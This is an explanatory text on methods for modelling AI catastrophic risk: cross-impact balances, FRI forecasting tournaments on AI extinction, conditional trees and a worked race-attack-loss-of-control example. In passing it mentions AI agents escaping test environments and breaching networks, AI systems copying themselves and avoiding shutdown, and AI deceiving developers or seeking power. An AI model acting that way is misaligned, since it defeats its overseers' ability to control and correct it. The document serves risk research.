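A self-consistent scenario would last if the scores were right and nothing disturbed it. The self-consistency test does not show how likely the scenario is to come about. In the version of the three-factor example where incidents have no effect on regulation, both the safe and the dangerous scenarios pass, and the matrix gives no reason to call either more probable.

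The world can also spend a long time in scenarios that are not self-consistent. Ross and Ross start their pathways in 2025 from such a scenario because their panel thought it best described Germany at the time.

To see how a scenario might change, an analyst can use a procedure that Weimer-Jehle calls succession. Each factor that is in the wrong state moves to the state with the highest total, and the analyst tests the new scenario. In the original example, starting from an intense race, loose rules and rare incidents, this gives the following path:

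1. Intense race, loose rules, rare incidents.
2. Incidents become frequent because of the race and the loose rules.
3. The incidents lead to strict rules.
4. The strict rules slow the race.
5. Incidents become rare, and the scenario is self-consistent.

Incidents are frequent in the second, third and fourth scenarios, all of which fail the test. Suppose each step takes a year, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2% in a year with frequent incidents and 0.1% in a year with rare ones. The total risk over those three years is then about 6%. An analyst who looked only at the final scenario would report a risk of 0.1% a year and miss most of the danger.

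Succession also assumes that society is always able to respond. The rules become strict because incidents were frequent, but an incident that destroyed the government's ability to regulate would end the sequence. If the analyst added "catastrophe" as a state, the procedure could move the world out of it once other states scored higher. To model an irreversible catastrophe, the analyst would have to add a rule that prevents this.

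### Adding weights, time steps and shocks

Some analysts use succession to compare consistent scenarios. They start from every possible combination and count how many lead to each scenario, which gives its "weight". But the count depends on the updating rule. In the version where incidents have no effect on regulation, if all the misplaced factors change at once, three of the eight starting points lead to the dangerous scenario, two lead to the safe one, and three lead to an endless alternation. If only the most misplaced factors change at each step, five lead to the dangerous scenario and three to the safe one. Under both rules, the count gives every starting point equal importance, including some that nobody thinks resemble the present.

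Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, nevertheless proposes using weights to find the most probable path. Experts fill in a separate matrix for each period, and the analyst links the scenarios with the highest weight in successive periods. Zhao points out that this can join an extremely good scenario to an extremely bad one in the next period if their weights are equal, and suggests having experts vote or assign extra weights. Those judgements, rather than the matrices, would then determine much of the path.

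The separate matrices are still useful, because the effect of one factor on another can change over time. In the AI example, the effect of incidents on regulation might score 0 until governments have agencies able to investigate them, and +2 afterwards. A world that started with an intense race and loose rules would enter the dangerous scenario and stay there until the second matrix applied. The total risk would then depend mainly on how long the first period lasted, which the scores don't indicate.

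An older approach, which Zhao calls dynamic cross-impact balances, has experts build a new matrix when a factor crosses a threshold. Zhao considers it more laborious, because nobody knows in advance whether another matrix will be needed. For AI, its advantage would be that regulation could change in response to events instead of on a preset date.

A matrix may also have no self-consistent scenario. In the original example, suppose that rare incidents weaken support for regulation more than before, so that they give strict rules -2 instead of -1. None of the eight scenarios is then self-consistent. Succession produces a cycle in which the rules lapse, the race intensifies, incidents become frequent, strict rules return, the race slows and incidents become rare again. This forecast is plausible, and worrying because every round brings another dangerous period, but an analyst who looked only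 for self-consistent scenarios would find none. Ross cites a criticism by Salo and colleagues that consistency tests can admit few scenarios or none.

Random shocks can show how easily a consistent scenario breaks down. Ross and Ross use one kind that changes the scores in the matrix and another that changes the totals during succession and partly carries over into the next period. In the original three-factor example, strict and loose rules tie in the safe scenario, so even a small shock in favour of loose rules would loosen them. The race would then intensify and incidents would become frequent before the rules tightened again.

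Ross extended this work using the same German energy matrix. In one set of 500 runs, Ross made the scores uncertain, increased that uncertainty over time, and added shocks. Emissions were still high at the end of 2.8% of these runs, compared with none or almost none in the other sets. The 2.8% depends on how much Ross allowed the scores to vary, so it is not the probability of high emissions.

Ross also limited the number of changes in each five-year period to seven, so a period could end before the scenario had settled. In runs with one unusually strong shock in 2030, 43% of periods ended in a scenario that failed the test. This was partly due to the limit, which Ross introduced because the matrix would otherwise have led most pathways to the same end point. But the simulation records how far each scenario is from consistency, so an analyst of AI risk could look for dangerous combinations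 along a pathway as well as at its end.

Ross warns against reading such pathways as forecasts of how a real system will adjust, describing them as "structured expert judgement stepped through time". The analyst chooses the length of a step, the size of the shocks and the limit on changes. In the three-factor example, those choices would decide whether the world spent three months or three years with frequent incidents, and the analyst could not tell from the scores which was right.

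## Conditional forecasts by people who disagree about AI extinction risk

Cross-impact balances do not use probabilities, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has asked people for exact probabilities of human extinction. Its work tests whether people agree more after exchanging arguments under good conditions and, if they still disagree, whether conditional questions show which future events they disagree about.

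### The persuasion tournament

Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general took part in FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament had 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100.

Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The exchange of reasons resembles a good Delphi study, but here participants could also gain by persuading each other.

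These rewards could not work normally for the most important questions, because FRI cannot score a forecast about 2100 for decades and nobody who correctly predicts extinction will collect a prize. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had described the subject as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

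*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. The experts were also more pessimistic about other causes of extinction, but the gap was much wider for AI. Neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025).

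Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, partly spent on a dozen other questions, was not enough time to absorb them. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted he had been unprepared to explain why he thought AI was underrated, because he had almost forgotten that intelligent people thought otherwise.

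### Eight weeks of argument

FRI designed its next project partly to answer these objections. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI found many of them through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and expected them to put the risk above 10%.

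The question was about existential catastrophe, which covered extinction and also any collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics prepared by reading the main arguments for concern. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for events that would change their minds. The rest of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if it became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

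| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small convergence in the table may have had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said the reason was the response of governments and the public to AI, which had become much stronger since the release of GPT-4. A comparison group that followed the news without debating would have shown how much of the fall was due to the project.

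The result weakens the idea that the two sides simply misunderstood each other, because both could summarise the opposing arguments well. It is less informative about AI researchers in general, because FRI chose people for their strong disagreement and the size of the gap reflects that selection.

The gap also remains when the question allows for survivors. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%.

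### Events that would narrow the gap

Participants and staff proposed about 250 "cruxes", which here means events (usually before 2030) that would change someone's forecast for 2100. One of the best was whether an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR (then called ARC Evals), would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

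Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they wanted a real demonstration before trusting a theoretical argument. If years of progress passed without one, the concerned group would be less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one person from each group, learning the answer would reduce the expected disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

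The effect is so small partly because people with coherent forecasts can't expect new information to move those forecasts in a particular direction. If they did, they should change them now. So if the two sides agree on how likely an event is, the average gap between their forecasts after learning whether it happened will be the same as the gap today, as long as the concerned side remains more worried. An event can reduce the expected gap only if the two sides disagree about its probability.

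Here is an invented example:

| | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 50% | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |

The gap is 24 points now. It would be 24.5 if the event happened and 19.5 if it didn't. FRI combines the two people's probabilities for the event by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 25% here. The expected gap is then 0.25 × 24.5 + 0.75 × 19.5 = 20.75 points. If both people had given the event a 25% chance and the current gap had been 20.75 points, the expected reduction from learning the answer would have been zero.

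In the tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments but disagreed about extinction risk, so the next few years may not settle the argument.

The concerned group's most informative questions were about whether researchers could make AI systems safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems causing harm by seeking power. Economic effects and many measures of AI capability, which take up much of the public debate, did little to change either group's forecast. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds, perhaps because this would suggest that surprising evidence had appeared.

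People may agree on a measurement but still disagree about what it means. METR (2025) ran a pilot study with FRI on what would happen if AI systems could automate AI research, because experts disagreed so much about what test results in that area implied.

The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Even if every catastrophe required such AI, dividing each group's final median for catastrophe by its final median for such AI gives a risk of roughly 0.1% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned once it exists. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about what would happen after powerful AI is developed.

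The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed partly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups were much closer on the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. The concerned group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The two groups would still give very different advice to a government choosing policies for the next decade.

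### Ranking questions with conditional trees

The METR question came from a long search in which participants could propose anything. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic way to find such questions. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network that leads from possible events to one final outcome, in this case AI-caused extinction by 2100.

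The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then named an event that was at least 10% likely by an early date, often 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. The interviewee then assumed the event had happened and looked for a further warning sign at a later date, then another. Staff turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to have definite answers.

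To rank a question, a forecaster needs three numbers. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, the chance of a warning signal is 20%, and the chance of a catastrophe if the signal appears is 15%. These determine the risk if it does not appear:

(0.05 - 0.20 × 0.15) / 0.80 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

The signal's absence is therefore informative too, since it would halve the risk. FRI measures a change in a forecast from p to q by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

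K(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 - q) × ln((1 - q) / (1 - p)).

The value of a question is the average of this quantity over its two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. FRI then divides it by the value of being told outright whether the catastrophe will happen. The signal above scores about 10% of that maximum. The other rows here are invented for comparison:

| Signal | Chance | Risk if it appears | Risk if it doesn't | Share of maximum |
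|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning from the example | 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Near-disaster | 1% | 60% | 4.4% | 6% |
| Routine technical advance | 50% | 6% | 4% | 0.5% |

The near-disaster would be far more alarming than the warning, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is less useful on average. Ranking events this way is sensible for choosing which questions to forecast, but an organisation deciding which events need an emergency plan might rank them differently.

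Eight sceptical superforecasters gave quick answers to all 75 questions, then spent longer on a shorter list. Eleven concerned experts each answered some of the same questions. For 2030, both groups' top-ranked event was AI systems preventing many people from using their money, voting, moving freely, getting online, or obtaining housing or work.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. On average, the superforecasters said this event would make extinction 13 times as likely, but almost all of the increase came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven thought the event was more likely, but on average they would hardly have changed their forecasts. None of the differences between questions in the superforecasters' ranking was statistically significant.

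The questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on public forecasting websites, measured by how far the superforecasters expected to change their own minds. This result doesn't show that the events are better warnings of extinction.

The study also can't show whether training or outlook explains the differences between the groups, because every superforecaster was sceptical and every expert was concerned. The study's experts gave an average extinction risk of about 17%, far above the 3% given by the median AI expert in the tournament.

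### What one column leaves out

These rankings would fill the extinction column of a cross-impact matrix that has one column for each affected event. Each entry gives the chance of extinction if one other event happens. The numbers have to be coherent, as in a matrix of conditional probabilities, and the survey software prompted people to revise answers that were not.

Unlike the rest of the matrix, the column does not show how the intermediate events affect one another. An analyst with only the column can't tell how much two warning signs together should raise the estimated risk. Suppose that an AI system deceiving its developers and an AI system seeking power would each, alone, raise the estimate from 5% to 15%. If both signs come from the same incident, the second may add nothing, and the estimate stays at 15%. If each independently triples the risk, the estimate rises to 45%.

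McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this for four of the events by asking seven superforecasters for the probability of every combination of the four happening or not, and for the risk of extinction in each. That required two estimates for each of 16 combinations, or 32 per person. The 13 questions on the original shortlist would have produced 8,192 combinations.

In one of the four events, experts judge that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible at low cost. In another, AI unintentionally kills more than a million people and the global response is ineffective. The superforecasters put the chance of both happening at 2.8%. If both did, the average extinction risk would rise from 0.94% to 6.2%. The risk would be about 11 times its starting level if all four events happened, and about a third of that level if none did.

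The starting figure of 0.94% was much higher than the 0.25% in the main survey. Two people had raised their forecasts, one from 1% to 4.2%, either because of events in the intervening months or because thinking through the combinations had changed their minds. The researchers also averaged the probabilities of the combinations separately from the risks within them, which can pair one person's high probability for a combination with another person's high risk. SaferAI avoided this kind of mixture in its cyber simulation by using one expert per run.

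The links in a conditional tree need not be causal either. One question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no highly capable AI system that passed alignment tests. The experts gave extinction a higher probability if this happened, while the superforecasters gave it a slightly lower one. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of a safe system as evidence that there would be no highly capable AI at all. That inference is reasonable, but it would be a poor reason to oppose alignment research.

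### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks or competitions, and AI progressed faster than most participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened:

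| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on every question, but they had also thought each of these outcomes less likely than not. They forecast that the first gold medal would come in 2030, while the superforecasters forecast 2035.

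All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are weaker evidence for the experts' view of AI than four independent results would be. If the questions were independent, someone who had thought the two groups equally credible should now favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. If the results amount to a single surprise, the odds are only between two and four to one.

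The experts' advantage did not extend to the other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. The experts expected renewable hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Simple rules do well when most quantities change slowly and most unlikely events don't happen, but they are little help with a catastrophe that has never happened.

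The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), FRI concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Experts who had seen ChatGPT were therefore making the same mistake that superforecasters made in 2022, before its release.

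The contrast between experts and superforecasters has also become less clear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert dated artificial general intelligence to 2050 and the median superforecaster to 2047, assuming it arrives this century. In another survey, superforecasters gave a 70% chance and experts a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. These results show that superforecasters are not uniformly the more sceptical group, but not that anybody changed their mind, because the people and questions differ from those of 2022.

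### From faster progress to catastrophe

Underestimating AI progress matters for catastrophic risk only to the extent that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The panel's median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

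To estimate the overall risk, an analyst also needs the probability of each scenario. With the moderate scenario left out for simplicity, a 20% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If the experts underestimated progress and the true chance is 60%, the overall risk is 6.8%. Better forecasts of progress could therefore nearly double the estimate even if the experts didn't change either conditional forecast.

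The scenario probabilities have proved hard to collect. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report on the panel stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would later choose "rapid" as the best description. Someone almost certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of a divided panel to call it rapid. The institute revised the report after readers pointed out the discrepancy in November 2025.

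The conditional forecasts are also difficult to check, because only one scenario will come true. The panel expects the FBI to record $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. If progress is rapid, analysts can compare the first figure with the recorded losses, but they can't observe what the losses would have been under slow progress, so they can't directly test how much the faster progress added.

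The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-range accuracy in the tournament and views on long-term risks were all close to zero. The accuracy results therefore currently give no reason to prefer an extinction forecast of 3% to one of 0.38%. There could still be a real connection, because the accuracy score was based on 38 questions, some of them closely related, and is a noisy measure of skill.

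A good record of short-range forecasting is most useful for judging someone's forecasts of the early steps on a pathway, such as how soon AI systems will acquire a particular ability, and much less useful for judging their forecasts of how those systems and governments would then behave.

Waiting until 2100 would not settle the dispute between the two groups in the adversarial collaboration either. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that no catastrophe would happen by then, and the sceptics gave 99.88%. If none happens, someone who started out thinking the groups equally credible would favour the sceptics by only about 56% to 44%.

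The next tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. McCaslin and colleagues propose also checking that year whether forecasters update on the conditional-tree questions as they said they would. If a warning sign appears and people who said they would triple their estimates leave them unchanged, the conditional forecasts were poor predictors of even the forecasters' own beliefs.

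## One set of AI risks analysed with all three tools

This section compares the three methods by applying them to the same three events, all of which could happen within five years: a race between AI developers that shortens safety testing (R), a mass-casualty attack carried out with the help of AI (A), and a loss of control over AI systems (B). An analyst maps how the events influence one another, asks a Delphi panel for the probabilities, and then combines the answers in a cross-impact calculation. The panel and all its numbers are invented. The arrows on the map have some published support, but the amount varies widely.

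### Three arrows and the evidence for them

On the map, arrows lead from the race to the attack and to the loss of control. A third arrow leads from the attack to the loss of control, because a government that has suffered such an attack may hand more of its defence to AI.

The arrows from the race assume that competition makes developers less careful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, describes developers rushing out releases after a competitor announces a breakthrough, often cutting short the safety evaluations they had planned. A shorter evaluation is less likely to reveal that a model can help someone make a weapon, or that it evades its operators' instructions. This argument supports both arrows but doesn't show how strong either effect is.

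In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster but added to the player's own risk, and people made it when they were falling behind. The result may not carry over to companies, which have lawyers, regulators and their reputations to consider. But most of the danger in a real race would fall on outsiders, which gives developers less reason for caution than the players had.

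*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which the prospect of a disaster that harms everyone doesn't restrain the race. The disaster harms every developer equally, so the harm cancels out, however large it is, when a developer compares deploying with waiting. A developer that expected its own caution to make the disaster less likely would still have a reason to wait.

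*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) supports the arrow from the race to the loss of control. It argues that racing countries would have less time for safety research, would divert people and money from it, and would find it harder to cooperate. However, the three researchers doubt that the United States and China are already racing, because China does not clearly behave as if it were and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. Companies could still race each other, so the panel would need to know whether the question is about countries or companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also assumes that racing sacrifices some safety, but two of the three researchers wrote it, so it adds little independent support.

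The arrow from the attack to the loss of control has the weakest evidence. It assumes that governments would respond to AI attacks by relying more on AI. There are some signs of this. After AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' networks in 2026, the British government announced plans to use advanced AI for cyber defence, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, urge the European Union to invest in AI defences too. Google considers it unfeasible to defend at human speed against attacks at machine speed, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'*, although Google also offers an AI defence service. None of these responses followed a mass-casualty attack, and the British pilot projects helped find and fix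 flaws in government systems, which is far less than putting AI in charge of defence.

For the arrow to hold, this reliance must also lead to a loss of control. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that defenders may delegate decisions even to unreliable AI agents because the agents are fast or too numerous to supervise. Such agents could disconnect systems or wipe computers by mistake or because attackers trick them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a series of sensible-looking decisions could leave a country unable to remove AI from its military without endangering its security. Both are arguments about incentives, and neither describes a catastrophe that has happened.

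Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, come closest to examining the whole arrow. They ask whether conflicts that aren't between great powers, including those with non-state groups, make a loss of control more likely. Such a conflict could lead people to deploy AI hastily, give it more autonomy and miss signs of failure. They consider this the most speculative of the three links they study, and they give good reasons against it. Commanders may avoid unpredictable systems when mistakes are costly, and AI may assist human decision-makers without replacing them. *One does not simply defend agentically*, a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do.

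### Seven questions for the panel

The organiser has to define the events before asking about them. Kempkey and colleagues count some of the 2026 escapes as loss-of-control incidents, so a panellist using their definition could say that B has already happened. In this example, B happens only if operators cannot stop an AI system for a month and it causes at least 10,000 deaths. A must also cause at least 10,000 deaths. R means that at least two leading developers halve their planned safety tests to keep up with competitors. The questions must also specify that the race begins before the other events, and that the attack comes before any loss of control it influences.

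After the last round, the panel's medians are:

| Event | Circumstances | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Race | | 50% |
| Attack | Race | 10% |
| Attack | No race | 2% |
| Loss of control | Race and attack | 30% |
| Loss of control | Attack, no race | 10% |
| Loss of control | Race, no attack | 6% |
| Loss of control | Neither | 2% |

Each of these seven answers concerns a different situation, so they can't contradict one another, and a coherence check can't reveal that someone misread a question. The organiser could instead ask the panel directly for the overall chance of a loss of control. The seven answers imply 5.3%, so a direct answer of 15% would suggest that the panel had in mind a cause that is missing from the map.

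### Combining the answers

In 10,000 equally likely futures, 5,000 have a race. An attack happens in 10% of those, or 500, and a loss of control follows in 30% of the 500, or 150. The same steps fill in the rest of the table:

| | Both catastrophes | Attack only | Loss of control only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 150 | 350 | 270 | 4,230 | 5,000 |
| No race | 10 | 90 | 98 | 4,802 | 5,000 |
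| Total | 160 | 440 | 368 | 9,032 | 10,000 |

So P(A) is 6% and P(B) is 5.3%. Both catastrophes happen in 1.6% of futures, about five times the 0.32% expected if they were independent. At least one happens in 9.7%.

Most of the 1.6% comes from the arrow from the attack to the loss of control, which has the weakest evidence. Without that arrow, the chance of a loss of control would be 6% in a race and 2% otherwise, whether or not there had been an attack. Both catastrophes would then happen in 0.32% of futures, compared with 0.24% if they were independent. The shared cause alone would therefore make both happening a third more likely, and adding the arrow multiplies that probability by five.

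The same futures give a cross-impact matrix of conditional probabilities:

| If this happens | Chance of race | Chance of attack | Chance of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | | 10% | 8.4% |
| Attack | 83% | | 27% |
| Loss of control | 80% | 30% | |

As with the three safeguards earlier, judgements about pairs don't determine the probabilities for all three together. This matrix and the three overall probabilities are consistent with any chance from 12% to 32% of a loss of control after an attack during a race, and with any chance from 0% to 100% after an attack without a race.

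### Observing an attack and causing one

The matrix gives a 27% chance of a loss of control if there is an attack. This is the right figure for someone who knows that an attack has happened but not whether there is a race. Of the 600 futures with an attack, 500 also have a race, so an attack is evidence of a race, which would itself make a loss of control more likely.

Now suppose that somebody brings about an attack for reasons unrelated to the race. The chance of a race stays at 50%, and the chance of a loss of control is

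P(B|do(A)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.

The word "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation. It comes from Judea Pearl's work on predicting the effects of deliberate changes, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists among the foundations of the field. The distinction affects how much a government should expect to reduce the risk by preventing attacks. Preventing every attack would leave a 4% chance of a loss of control, so an attack adds 16 percentage points. The chance is 27% in futures that happen to contain an attack and 3.9% in those that don't, so comparing these would overstate the effect by almost half.

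An analyst can't infer the direction of the arrows from the probabilities, so it has to come from the map. The same 10,000 futures would also fit a map on which an attack starts the race, perhaps because governments respond with crash programmes to build better AI. On that map, causing an attack would give a 27% chance of a loss of control, because the race would be one of the attack's effects. To choose between the maps, the analyst would need evidence about what happened first and why.

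With the original map, the effects of three policies are:

| Policy | Attack | Loss of control | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.0% | 5.3% | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Prevent the race | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| Prevent the attack | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Stop an attack from increasing the risk of losing control | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

Preventing the race lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe as much as preventing every attack does. The last policy, perhaps a rule that people must keep control of automated defences, makes it much less likely that one catastrophe follows the other. It doesn't change the chance of at least one, because it only helps after an attack. The table may also overstate this policy's benefit, because AI defences might prevent some attacks and the map has no arrow for that.

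### What the panel's median hides

Suppose the answers behind the 30% median ranged from 5% to 60%. With the other medians unchanged, the chance of both catastrophes could be anywhere from 0.35% to 3.1%. Readers would not see this ninefold difference if a report gave only the 1.6% figure.

The lowest answer is below the 6% chance of a loss of control in a race without an attack, so this panellist thinks an attack would make people slightly more careful with AI, as in Kempkey and colleagues' counterargument. The panel therefore also disagrees about whether the arrow on the map should have a plus or a minus, and the organiser should report both positions.

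Taking the median of each answer can also mix different people's views, a problem that SaferAI avoided by using one expert per run. Consider three people who all give the race a 50% chance:

| Panellist | Attack in a race | Loss of control after it | Chance of the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Second | 10% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Third | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |

Multiplying the medians gives 1.5%, but the median panellist's own result is 0.6%.

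### How errors pass from one step to the next

Murray and colleagues work in a similar order, building scenarios before asking experts for numbers and running simulations. This order makes sense because the map determines which questions the experts are asked. Without an arrow from the attack to the loss of control, nobody would ask how the attack changes the chance of losing control. But the later steps rarely correct mistakes in earlier ones.

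If the group had forgotten to include the race, the panel could still have given a 6% chance of an attack and a 27% chance of a loss of control after an attack, and the calculation would have produced the correct 1.6% chance of both. But the analyst would have taken the 27% as the effect of an attack and never considered slowing the race, though that policy reduces both risks.

The present map may have omissions too. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare, which could lead to a loss of control even without a terrorist attack. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that merely perceived threats, perhaps exaggerated by companies selling AI defences, may tempt governments to bring AI into decisions about war. If so, fear of an attack needs its own box on the map. Kempkey and colleagues identify the spread of AI capabilities as a driver of several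 risks, and caution that analysts who study each pathway separately may count the effect of this spread more than once.

Panellists' comments can help organisers find omissions that ratings alone would not show. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, one participant suspected that interactions between many AI agents could be a key mechanism behind the loss of human agency. The study treated these as two separate risks. An organiser who found such a comment in the first round could add an arrow between them to the causal map and ask about it in the next round.

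If the whole panel shares a bias, multiplying its answers enlarges that bias, as in the cyber model. If the 50%, 10% and 30% along the main route should have been 33%, 6.7% and 20%, the chance of all three events is 0.44% instead of 1.5%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that most current models assume their parameters are independent, although this is rarely justified. The seven answers in this small example form 21 pairs whose errors could be related. For instance, someone who underestimates how capable AI will become could set several answers too low.

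The map also has no loop from attacks back to races. After an attack, governments might force developers to slow down, or they might race harder to build better defences. Suppose the same probabilities apply again in the next five years, except that an attack in the first period changes the chance of a race in the second. If the attack lowers that chance to 20%, the risk of at least one catastrophe in the second period is 6.2%; if it raises the chance to 80%, the risk is 13%. An analyst who left out the loop would report 9.7% in both cases, and more careful answers to the original seven questions would not correct the error.

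### When to stop before numbers

A map may be enough if no plausible number would change the decision. The dispute over the 30% doesn't affect the case for slowing the race, which lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 9.7% to 4.0% whichever answer is right. But it matters a great deal for the rule about automated defences, which would reduce the chance of both catastrophes by about a tenth if the figure is 5% and by about nine tenths if it is 60%. More expert time on that question would be worthwhile for a government considering the rule, but not for one deciding only whether to slow the race.

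The organiser should also hold back if panellists disagree about what an event means or which way an arrow points. Kempkey and colleagues gave no figures for loss of control because, they said, figures would create "false precision". For their better-supported links, they used the verbal scale of British intelligence assessments, in which "highly likely" expresses confidence that a factor will increase. They warn readers not to take it to mean a large increase.

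Murray and colleagues do not claim that their quantitative method suits diffuse risks that develop through cascading effects over time. A government's gradually increasing dependence on automated defence seems to be such a risk. Murray and colleagues still see value in building a model without numbers, because it shows which capabilities combine to create a danger and where further tests would be most useful. For the attack arrow, an analyst could start by finding out which defence decisions governments already let AI make without approval.

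### Updating the example after an incident

If an attack happened, the probability of a race would rise from 50% to 83%, and the probability of a loss of control from 5.3% to 27%. If investigators already knew that there was a race, the probability of a loss of control would be 30%. These updates assume that the panel learned nothing new about the world from the attack. If the government responded by letting AI systems shut down networks without human approval, the panel might need to raise the 30% estimate. If the government responded by making developers slow down, the analyst would need to add the missing loop.

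Smaller incidents need the same care. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, and the panel thinks this is twice as likely if there is a race than if there isn't. The probability of a race then rises to 67%, and the probability of at least one catastrophe rises from 9.7% to 11.6%. But the escape may also be direct evidence that developers cannot contain their systems, which would raise the chances of a loss of control whether or not there is a race. If panellists had already taken the escape into account when revising those chances, applying its full effect again would count it twice.

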